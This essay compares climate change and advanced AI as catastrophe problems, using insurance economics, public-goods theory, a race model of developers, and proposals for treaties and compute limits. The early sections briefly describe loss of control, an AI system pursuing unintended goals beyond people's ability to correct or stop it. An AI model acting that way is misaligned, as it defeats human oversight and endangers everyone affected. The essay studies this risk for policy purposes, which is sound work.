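# How climate change and advanced AI differ as catastrophe problems

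## The two causal chains and the arguments carried from one to the other

Present-day climate change is a warming of the planet that people cause mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that equal or surpass people across a wide range of intellectual work. Some scientists, economists and philosophers regard both as possible global catastrophes. Climate change became a field of study first, and many arguments for acting against catastrophic AI risk follow patterns that climate scientists and economists had already worked out: insure against ruin, act early, set a common limit, and make those who cause harm pay. AI risk here covers what AI systems might do, or what people might do with them, but not the electricity that data centres use or the resulting emissions.

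Climate change is one of many things to which AI has been compared. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists it alongside the invention of fire, first contact with aliens, the human brain and nuclear fission. The review defends loose analogies because a comparison can alert people to what will fail, or get them to discuss more ambitious proposals, even when the two domains differ a good deal. Copying a policy or an argument from one domain to the other requires a closer match. An argument rests on premises about how the harm happens, and those that are true of carbon dioxide may not hold for software.

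### How each harm comes about

The climate chain starts when people burn fuel for energy, which releases carbon dioxide (CO2). Oceans and plants absorb some of it, and the rest builds up in the air and traps heat. The warming causes heat stress, floods, failed harvests, and rising seas. CO2 is a stock pollutant, meaning that the harm depends on the total accumulated rather than the amount emitted each year, so a year of lower emissions still makes the problem worse. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman noted that CO2 never exceeded 300 parts per million in 800,000 years of ice-core records, but was above 390 by 2011. He also stressed that every link in the chain is uncertain. Economists must guess how policy will change emissions, how much CO2 will stay in the air, how far temperatures will rise, how that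 will affect each region, and what the losses are worth, and the errors compound with each guess.

The AI chain starts when a company spends money on computing power and uses it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on large collections of text and tasks. More training compute (the number of calculations in the training), together with better methods and data, generally yields a more capable model. The company then deploys the model by selling access to it or using it for the company's own work. Damage can follow in two ways. Somebody may use the system to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or the system may pursue something its developers did not intend, in a way that people can no longer correct or stop, which researchers call loss of control. Loss of control could happen even before release, while the developer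 is still testing the system.

The two chains have the same outline. Each begins with something people want and will pay for, and each can end in worldwide harm that falls mostly on people who had no say. The middle links are less alike. Scientists can use physics to estimate a rough range of warming from a given amount of CO2, but nobody has found a law that relates an AI system's capability to the amount of damage it would cause.

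### Six arguments and what each assumes

Six climate-derived arguments recur in the case for acting on AI risk. Each needs something to be true of the hazard.

| Argument | What it recommends | The premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Spend heavily now against a small chance of ruin, even if the likely outcome is mild | Nobody can put a reassuringly low figure on ruin, and the spending really lowers the chance |
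| Early action | Act before the damage shows | The cause of harm builds up and is hard to undo |
| Common limit | Agree on a world total and divide it | Harm depends on one measurable total, wherever the contributions come from |
| Pricing | Charge those who cause the harm | The harm falls on others, someone can measure each party's share, and a charge makes them cause less |
| Treaty | Bring in nearly all countries | The harm is global, and countries outside the agreement can undo the restraint of those inside |
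| Expert assessment | Have governments act on a joint scientific report, as they do with the UN climate panel (IPCC) | Researchers share enough evidence to agree, and their findings stay true long enough to use |

The premises are largely independent. A charge on AI developers could prove unworkable while the case for insurance still held, so deciding whether AI in general is "like climate change" settles very little.

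For climate, the early-action premise rests on measurements of how long CO2 lasts in the air. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, gave rough estimates of how much of each unit emitted remains: about 70% after ten years, 35% after a hundred and 20% after a thousand. Pollutants such as sulphur dioxide clear quickly, so a government can sensibly wait, watch and correct course. But by the time the signs of a disaster from CO2 are clear, most of the CO2 causing it is already in the air and will remain there for a long time. An early-action argument about AI needs a counterpart to this slow clearance, and the common-limit argument needs a counterpart to the carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world can still emit for a chosen level of warming.

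*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) already applies the treaty argument to AI. It presents climate diplomacy as both a model and a warning, though its example of success is the Montreal Protocol, an agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It credits that success to a clear scientific consensus, the existence of substitute technologies, and money and technical help that made joining attractive to poorer countries. It expects AI to be harder because development moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. Substitutes look like the most doubtful of the Protocol's conditions for AI, because a refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different coolant, while a company that gives up AI capability gives up what it sells.

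### The dismal theorem

The insurance argument has the most developed theory. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It can usually neglect extreme outcomes because, as outcomes get worse, their probability shrinks faster than their harm grows. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman proved that under certain conditions the probability does not shrink fast enough to neglect the extremes, a result he called the dismal theorem.

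The argument starts from an unknown multiplier that turns a cause into harm. In the climate case, this is roughly how much warming a doubling of CO2 eventually brings. Researchers infer it from data and prior knowledge. Weitzman labels the data *n* and suggests picturing it as the number of independent studies. Prior knowledge, *k*, is how firmly theory rules out very large values before anyone looks at the data.

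Researchers have to estimate both the average outcome and how widely outcomes spread around it, and the spread may be larger than they think. If they knew the spread exactly, the probabilities might follow a bell curve, on which extremes quickly become negligible. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the evidence gives a curve with a similar middle but a fat tail, where probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse, roughly as 1/*s*<sup>*n*+*k*</sup> for a disaster of size *s*. Larger disasters also leave people poorer, so each further loss hurts them more than the last. In Weitzman's model, the value of one more unit of consumption rises exponentially with *s*.

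An exponential eventually overtakes any power. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* + *k* is 10 and the harm grows as *e*<sup>*s*</sup>. Harm times probability is about two millionths at *s* = 10, which looks safe to ignore, but it rises to about 1 at *s* = 36 and 53,000 at *s* = 50. With *n* + *k* at 20, it does not return to 1 until *s* is about 90. More knowledge means that the product becomes large only at higher values of *s*, and with enough knowledge a society can treat the far tail as irrelevant. When data and prior knowledge are scarce, the probability of disaster falls more slowly than its harm to welfare rises, and the worst cases dominate the expected harm.

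Taken literally, the sum is infinite. Weitzman makes it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies. He derives this minimum from a value-of-life parameter, which measures how much extra consumption people would demand for accepting a small added risk of death. If the parameter is 1,000, people would demand an extra thousandth of their consumption to accept a one-in-a-million risk. Weitzman takes about 100 as a fair reading of studies of individual lives and assumes that the value for a civilisation is a good deal higher.

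Weitzman's worked example sets the parameter at 1,000, the chance of ruin at 0.5% and risk aversion at 2. Risk aversion measures how steeply the pain of loss rises as people get poorer. With those settings, welfare is 1,000 units at today's consumption and zero in ruin, so a 0.5% chance of ruin lowers expected welfare by 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units. Giving up a share *w* of consumption for certain lowers welfare by 1/(1 − *w*) − 1 units. The two losses are equal when *w* is five sixths, so avoiding the risk is worth giving up about 83% of consumption.

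The answer depends almost entirely on the inputs. If the parameter is set back to 100, the same calculation gives 33%. If it stays at 1,000 but the chance of ruin is cut to one in 100,000, the figure drops to about 1%. Anyone who uses the example to justify spending on AI safety still has to defend a probability, and the shortage of data makes that hard.

Nordhaus's main objection was to the infinity. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) pointed out that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of it. It would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the odds of a strike were one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and no real society behaves like that. Nordhaus preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but finitely bad. Weitzman's 2009 reply had already answered this kind of criticism. It argued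 that capping the loss or cutting off the tail removes the infinity but leaves a large finite number, whose size depends on where the cap or cut goes, and nobody knows where that should be. Both points hold, since the infinity is an artefact and the 83% example does not depend on it, but the result of that example falls from 83% to 33% with a change in a parameter that no one can measure for a civilisation.

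Evidence on whether the theorem fits climate is mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimated how thick the tail of damage costs is in three standard climate-economy models. Results from two of the models did not support the theorem. According to the abstract, results from the third did with enough weight on the distant future, and a pooled analysis of earlier published estimates gave qualified support.

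Nordhaus made another point that matters more for AI. The theorem describes how bad the prospect is, but not whether any policy would improve it. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not influence what we do, so a fat tail justifies spending only on measures that work.

### Where AI falls in Weitzman's ranking

Weitzman thought several other risks might compare with climate change at their worst. His 2009 article lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles of exotic matter), pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". Nordhaus, who argued against Weitzman, included "robotic enslavement" in a similar list, but neither developed the idea.

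Weitzman used *n* and *k* to compare two of the other candidates with climate. For asteroids, *n* is high because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and how often large objects have struck the Earth, and the resulting probability is tiny. For genetically modified crops, *k* is high because countless mutations have already arisen in nature over millions of years, so it is implausible that a plant bred for human convenience will outcompete wild ones. Weitzman ranked both well below climate change, where data and prior knowledge about extremes are scarce.

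Weitzman never applied the same test to runaway computers, but by that test AI belongs with climate change or is a more extreme case. Nobody has observed a society losing control of machines more capable than itself, so *n* for that outcome is close to zero. AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of natural selection, a settled principle that would make disaster implausible from the start. Developers can test a system before release and operators can switch off hardware, but the dispute is over how well those safeguards would work against a very capable system.

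If ignorance alone were enough, any frightening story would make the list. Nordhaus had mocked the theorem on that ground, saying that people who accepted it would drown in anxiety about endless catastrophes. Weitzman replied that each serious candidate deserves its own rough estimate. For climate, he could cite published studies, which he crudely combined to get a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of eventual warming, and he thought no rival catastrophe had comparable evidence. An insurance argument for AI therefore needs not only a low *n* and *k* but also an account of how ruin would come about that is good enough to keep the probability away from zero.

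Economists have since applied the insurance reasoning to AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who must decide how much risk of human extinction to accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much to spend on reducing that risk. The spending turns out to be worthwhile even when the risk is low. In climate policy, the premium is mostly the extra cost of cleaner energy, but if reducing AI risk means slowing AI down, the premium includes the growth, and perhaps the medicines, that would have arrived sooner.

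### The comparison in use

Others draw on the political history of climate change. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* summarises a 2022 book chapter in which Seth Baum and colleagues look for lessons for AI in biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. They note that the fossil fuel industry played down the dangers of its product, and that AI companies could do the same. Across all four risks, they find that extreme severity may not be enough to bring about action, and that success often depends on winning over people who stand to lose from that action. These lessons apply wherever powerful companies profit from the risky activity, as they plainly do with AI. The insurance argument therefore has a practical weakness, because a government can accept that the stakes are enormous and still do nothing.

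In a 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, an energy policy researcher draws directly on Weitzman and calls AI "like climate change on steroids". He or she argues that in both cases the risk is existential even if small, it is global, and its effects could be irreversible. The researcher does not claim to know how likely the worst scenarios are but holds, as Weitzman did for climate, that even a small chance justifies a strong response. The article also includes a proposal for a "token tax" on AI, with the money going into a permanent public fund like those that Norway and Alaska built from oil. This tax is meant to share profits, unlike the charge in the pricing argument, which reflects the harm and is meant to reduce it.

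The article stresses a difference in timing. The greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts describe catastrophe within several years, and the author concludes that work to reduce AI risk must begin immediately. Climate policy is urgent because CO2 accumulates and lingers, whereas this argument for early action on AI rests on a deadline and would hold even if nothing were accumulating. A near deadline strengthens the case for haste but weakens the arguments for a treaty and for expert assessment, because negotiators and scientific panels usually need years to finish their work.

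## Many emitters and a few developers

How hard a treaty is to reach depends partly on how many parties it has to bind, but more on how one party's choices combine with everyone else's. Every country emits carbon dioxide, while only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so AI looks like the easier problem by number of parties alone. The two risks are also quite different in how the parties' choices combine.

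### Who emits and who trains

Three countries produce just over half of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, summarizes an annual international tally of emissions. China accounts for 32% of this year's projected total, the United States for 13%, India for 8%, the European Union for 6%, Japan for 2.5% and the rest of the world for the remaining 38%.

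The Carbon Majors database divides the same emissions by fuel producer, using records of each company's coal, oil, gas and cement production. Inside Climate News reported in *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* that half came from 38 companies five years earlier. Most of the biggest producers are not familiar brands. Five state-controlled producers, including Saudi Arabia's Aramco and Coal India, account for 18% of the 2024 total, while ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP together account for 5.5%.

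Nobody publishes a tally of dangerous AI capability, so researchers count models and chips instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI selects for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, 50 came from the United States and 30 from China. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5.

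Ownership of computing power is even more concentrated. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's capacity in chips for training and running AI models. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. The combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from an estimated 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. These five companies rent much of their capacity to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates, more tentatively, that OpenAI uses 10–15% of the world's working capacity and that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half.

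### How separate choices add up

No country can cause or prevent the worst climate outcomes alone. If a country that emits 2% of the world's CO2 stopped emitting, yearly global emissions would fall by 2%. Even if China and the United States both stopped, the remaining countries would emit about 21 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 a year.

Now suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%. If one developer makes its system perfectly safe, the total risk falls only to 7.8%, and if four do, it is still 2%. Carelessness by one developer has a much larger effect, since raising its risk from 2% to 20% raises the total to 26%. The total risk is 18% with ten developers at 2% each, and 64% if each of the original five runs a 2% risk with each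 of ten successive models.

The 2% is only an illustration, and independence is a strong assumption. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so one flaw could affect all of them. If they would all fail in the same circumstances, the chance of any failure would be 2%. But however their failures are related, a single developer can lower the total chance by at most its own chance of failure, while it can raise the total to nearly 100%.

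A climate agreement can therefore exempt small emitters without losing much of its effect, but an AI agreement cannot safely exempt a small company whose model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Barrett's types of public good

The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by how individual efforts combine to provide them. A global public good benefits every country, whether or not that country helped to pay for it, and the benefit does not shrink as more countries enjoy it. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced Barrett's classification and applied it to AI. The table below lists four of his types and adds where climate change and advanced AI fit.

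| Type | Supply depends on | One of Barrett's examples | Counterpart in climate or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Protecting the ozone layer | Cutting CO2 emissions |
| Weakest link | The smallest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Keeping every capable AI system under control |
| Single best effort | The most successful effort | Asteroid defence | Discovering a reliable method of alignment |
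| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing, and not using AI to dominate others |

AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead the development of advanced AI, and it treated technical safety as a single-best-effort good, meaning that everybody would benefit if one country solved the problem. That seems true of the research but not of its use. One laboratory can discover how to make a system safe, but adopting the discovery may take time and money, and it protects people only if everyone with a dangerous system adopts it, which makes adoption a weakest-link problem.

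Weakest-link problems give the strong a reason to help the weak. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) points out that the world can slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro but cannot eradicate polio unless every country takes part. By the same reasoning, leading AI developers should want to give their safety methods away, even to rivals. But sharing these methods has a drawback that polio vaccination does not. According to *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), some safety work also makes systems more capable, so a developer that shares it may strengthen a competitor.

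Finding someone to pay for alignment research may be easier. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett considers goods that countries either supply completely or not at all. The country that benefits most will probably supply such a good, even alone, if it would gain more than the whole cost. Barrett thinks the United States was in that position with polio vaccines. It could well be in that position with alignment research too, since the sums involved are small compared with what it stands to lose. No country is in that position with emissions, because none can stabilize the climate by cutting only its own. Restraint in AI has the same difficulty, since the United States can pay for research that China also uses but cannot hold back on China's behalf.

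### The free-rider game

In a simplified example, 100 identical countries can each cut one unit of emissions at a cost of 10. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that made the cut. If all of them cut, each gains 100 and pays 10, for a net gain of 90. But whatever the others do, a country's own cut costs it 10 and gains it only 1. Each country therefore prefers to leave the cutting to the others, so none of them cuts and all are worse off than if they all had.

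Within a country, the state solves such problems with taxes and fines. No government stands above countries, so they have to enforce their agreements themselves. Barrett's chapter gives two conditions for this. A country that leaves must lose more from the punishment than it gains by leaving, and the members who punish it must be better off than if they did not.

With many members, the second condition fails. Suppose all 100 countries have been cutting emissions and one leaves. Its net gain rises from 90 to 99. The others could retaliate by abandoning their own cuts, but each would lose 89, so the deserter has no reason to take the threat seriously. An agreement among 11 countries is more stable. Each member gains 11 and pays 10. If one leaves, the other ten only break even, so they lose nothing by quitting and the deserter can expect them to do it. The small agreement lasts, but it covers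 only 11% of emissions.

Something like this happened with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The United States declined to ratify it and the other members carried on anyway, which Barrett takes as evidence that the threat to punish was empty. Anomaly notes that Kyoto also set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, leaving more than 150 free to do nothing. The Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, a threat its members could carry out without damaging the ozone layer.

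### The race model

Free-riding means failing to contribute. In AI, the greater worry is competition, where each developer cuts corners because its rivals might. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

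When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team also slightly raises the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. It wins one race in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

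If every team can see the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own to *s* − Δ. Overtaking gives it a chance *s* − Δ of success, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and it falls as the gap narrows.

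With *μ* set to 1, so that the widest possible gap in capability just equals the full range of safety, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

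More rivals and more enmity usually increase the danger. Surprisingly, more information can too. Two moderately hostile teams take full precautions when neither knows its own or the other's progress, but they run a 42% risk once they can see each other's progress. A team that does not know where it stands plans for the average case, while a leader with a rival close behind has to respond to that rival. Adding teams reduces the danger, however, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

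The AI industry resembles the public-information case. Developers publish test scores with every release, and the gaps are narrow. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The table's percentages do not describe the real industry, because nobody has measured *μ* or *e*, and the directions of the effects are more believable than their sizes. The model also assumes one race with one winner and treats safety purely as a delay, although a company selling to banks and hospitals can gain customers by being reliable.

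The two games differ in how players react to each other. In the free-rider game, a country's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so one country's emissions do not lead another to emit more. In the race, one team's recklessness makes the others more reckless. Likewise, a developer that credibly becomes more careful, or less hostile, makes it easier for its rivals to be careful too.

### Whether waiting makes cooperation easier

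*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on advanced AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that cooperation gets easier over time on climate change but not on AI. Climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. As damage accumulates, a stable climate becomes the best outcome for everyone, and the game turns into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. The essay finds no such change in an AI race. AI capability does not run out with use, there may be no second round, and a rival's lead or a flaw in its system is hard to see from outside.

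The climate half of this argument is weaker than it looks. In the example with 100 countries, damage would have to become ten times as costly before a country gained by acting alone. Visible harm has not produced political agreement. Gilliver (2026) reports that 2024 was the hottest year on record and the first to exceed 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Yet at the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, opponents blocked a plan to move away from fossil fuels that more than 80 countries supported. Those opponents control 17 of the 20 largest emitters in the Carbon Majors list.

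Still, total CO2 emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before, and CSIRO counts 40 economies that cut fossil emissions significantly while growing, up from 22. It attributes this year's small projected fall in fossil emissions to solar and wind power and to an oil shock from the conflict with Iran. Time has helped the climate mainly through technology. Cheaper clean energy lowers the cost of cutting emissions, which reduces the incentive to free-ride just as effectively as greater climate damage would, without the harm.

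The essay's argument about AI also needs qualifying. Developers interact repeatedly, since the leading ones release several models a year, and each release is a chance to reward or punish the others' conduct. Failures in today's systems give some warning of later failures. The argument applies fully only to a last round in which somebody gains a permanent lead, and developers do not know when that round will come.

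The best reply to the essay's pessimism is in the essay itself. A developer benefits from winning only if it keeps control of what it builds. If racing makes loss of control likely, a developer gains nothing by coming first, and the prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt after all.

Whether a developer gains by rushing depends on how likely loss of control is. Suppose two developers can each rush or wait. Waiting gives a 95% chance of keeping control, and each developer values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and loss of control at 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one rushes, it finishes first. The table shows one developer's expected value when rushing leaves a 50% or a 90% chance of keeping control.

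| Choices | 50% chance of control | 90% chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| It rushes, the rival waits | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both rush | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| It waits, the rival rushes | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50%, the reply succeeds, because a developer that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too. Above about 71%, the reply fails. At 90%, for example, each developer rushes whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. A developer therefore still has reason to race when it sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, a risk most people would call appalling.

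Even at 50%, a developer that expects its rival to rush will rush too, because a disaster caused by the rival is no better than one it causes itself. With these numbers, it waits only if it sees at least a 37% chance that the rival will wait too. So evidence of danger helps, but it has to reach both sides, and each has to know that the other believes it.

### The closer parallel in climate policy

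Solar geoengineering resembles AI more closely than emissions do. The best-known proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space and cool the planet. This would probably be cheap enough for one large country to do alone, and it would affect every other country.

Weitzman called this a "free driver" problem, the reverse of free-riding, which produces too little of something. In a free driver problem, the party that wants the most sets the amount for everyone. Suppose five countries would like cooling of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 °C. If each can act cheaply, the last will keep going until it reaches 1 °C, and the other four will get more cooling than they wanted. Weitzman suggested requiring a supermajority of countries to approve any increase.

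In AI development too, the developer most willing to accept risk sets the level of risk for everyone. If developers are all guessing at the danger, the one that guessed lowest is likely to go first. AI Impacts' table lists geoengineering with asteroid defence as a single-best-effort good, for which enforcement is not normally difficult. That classification is fair if everybody wants geoengineering done, but for countries that fear the side effects, geoengineering is a problem of mutual restraint.

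Solar geoengineering differs from AI development in its incentives and its visibility. A country that cools the planet cools its rivals equally and gains no lasting advantage over them, so it has little reason to race. An AI developer, like a free driver, can act for everyone, but it also stands to gain privately by doing so. Other countries would notice a fleet of aircraft spraying the stratosphere, whereas a company can train a model inside a building without outsiders knowing what it is doing.

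### Agreeing to slow down

Some developers have started to discuss restraint in public. In late November 2026, as The Next Web reported, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI capability that would change over time, perhaps measured by perplexity. Days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic criticised the use of perplexity but offered to collaborate. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment find that Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while people in China's technology and policy circles are sceptical but do not reject the idea.

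Unlike countries, companies that make such agreements risk breaking competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back what they sell. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

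The suit shows a drawback of having only a few developers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, but competition authorities watch both closely in a concentrated industry. A limit imposed by governments would avoid much of this problem, since companies don't conspire by obeying a law. It would also bind developers that took no part in the discussions.

Whoever sets the limit has to check that others keep to it. This is fairly easy for fossil fuels, because coal mines are hard to hide and Carbon Majors uses production data going back to 1854. AI developers reveal much less. In 2025 they released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code, and Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems.

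*Why AGI is not like climate change* compares this with nuclear testing, where explosions leave traces in the ground and air, and suggests monitoring computing power as the nearest equivalent. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips, so inspectors could start by counting the chips it produces. But they would also need to know where the chips go and what they are used for. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. And since the largest developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, an inspector who finds a huge data centre would still have to find out whether it is training a frontier model or doing other work, such as recommending videos.

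In the race model, the danger can increase as rivals learn more about each other's capabilities. So an inspector should ideally confirm that developers are taking precautions without revealing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can also damage trust, and they do not resolve this conflict.

### What this means for a treaty

Barrett's reasoning about small agreements is more encouraging for AI than for climate. A climate pact among eleven of a hundred countries could hold together but would leave 89% of emissions untouched, whereas an AI pact among a few parties could cover nearly all the danger if they included every capable developer. The United States and China would be the obvious first members. An AI treaty therefore would not need the nearly universal membership that treaty proposals usually call for, and two governments can negotiate faster than nearly two hundred.

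Defection can hurt the remaining parties much more in an AI agreement than in a climate agreement. In the free-rider example, a country that deserts a full agreement raises its payoff from 90 to 99, and the payoff of each country that stays falls from 90 to 89. In the two-developer example with a 90% chance of control, the deserter goes from 0.71 to 0.90 and the other developer falls from 0.71 to 0.45. A climate treaty can survive one or two defectors, but an AI treaty between close rivals might collapse if one merely suspects the other of cheating.

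An AI treaty would therefore need inspections before it needed many signatories, and a penalty that hurts parties that leave more than those that stay. The most likely penalty is losing access to advanced chips, much as the Montreal Protocol used access to trade. That penalty is already somewhat weaker because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. The advantage of having only a few developers may not last either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best openly downloadable models are about four months behind the closed ones, so a treaty that binds only today's leaders would soon have to cover many more parties.

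## Whether AI has a counterpart to the carbon budget

Any agreement between AI developers, or between their governments, has to specify what it limits. Climate negotiators can use total CO2 emissions. For AI, researchers and companies have mainly suggested training compute, scores on collections of tests, and perplexity.

### Why the climate has a budget

Warming rises almost in a straight line with the total CO2 that people have emitted. The IPCC's 2021 report put the central estimate at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. This happens because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, so more of each tonne stays in the air.

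This makes it easy to calculate the warming from one year of emissions. *Low latency global carbon budget reveals strong land sink recovery in 2025* (2026) puts fossil emissions in 2025 at 10.38 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 38 billion tonnes of CO2. Deforestation and other land use bring the total to roughly 42 billion tonnes of CO2. At the central estimate, that adds 42/1,000 × 0.45 = 0.019 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.011 to 0.026 °C.

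Reversing the same calculation gives the carbon budget. *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, a yearly update by climate scientists, estimated in June 2025 that the world could emit 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of that year and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. That is about three years of emissions at the current rate.

Four properties make the budget usable:

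- Scientists can measure the quantity. They check estimated emissions against estimates of what the air, oceans and land have taken up. *Auditing the Global Carbon Budget* (2026) finds a mismatch of 0.61 billion tonnes of carbon a year in the 2025 edition of the main international tally, or about 5% of emissions.
- It adds up across emitters. A tonne from India warms the planet as much as a tonne from Canada.
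- The path hardly matters. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026), a finance paper, illustrates this with a budget of 310 billion tonnes. Emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year would exhaust it in just under eight years, and cutting them by 5% every year would stretch it to just under ten. The warming is about the same either way.
- The link to harm is stable, or nearly so. *Leveraging Multi-Model Land-Use Emissions Reveals a Rising Airborne Fraction of Atmospheric CO2* (2026) shows how the budget shrinks if a growing share of emissions stays in the air. By its formula, a rise in that share from 44% to 48% would cut a budget of 350 billion tonnes by 29 billion.

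The carbon budget is an inexact estimate. The airborne-fraction paper gives the IPCC's figure for 1.5 °C as 300–400 billion tonnes from the start of 2023. Two years of emissions account for only about 84 billion tonnes of the drop to 130 billion, and newer data and methods account for the rest. But climate scientists are refining their estimate of how much warming a tonne causes, while AI researchers have not yet agreed on what to count.

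### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10<sup>26</sup>, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, but they do not prohibit training with more compute.

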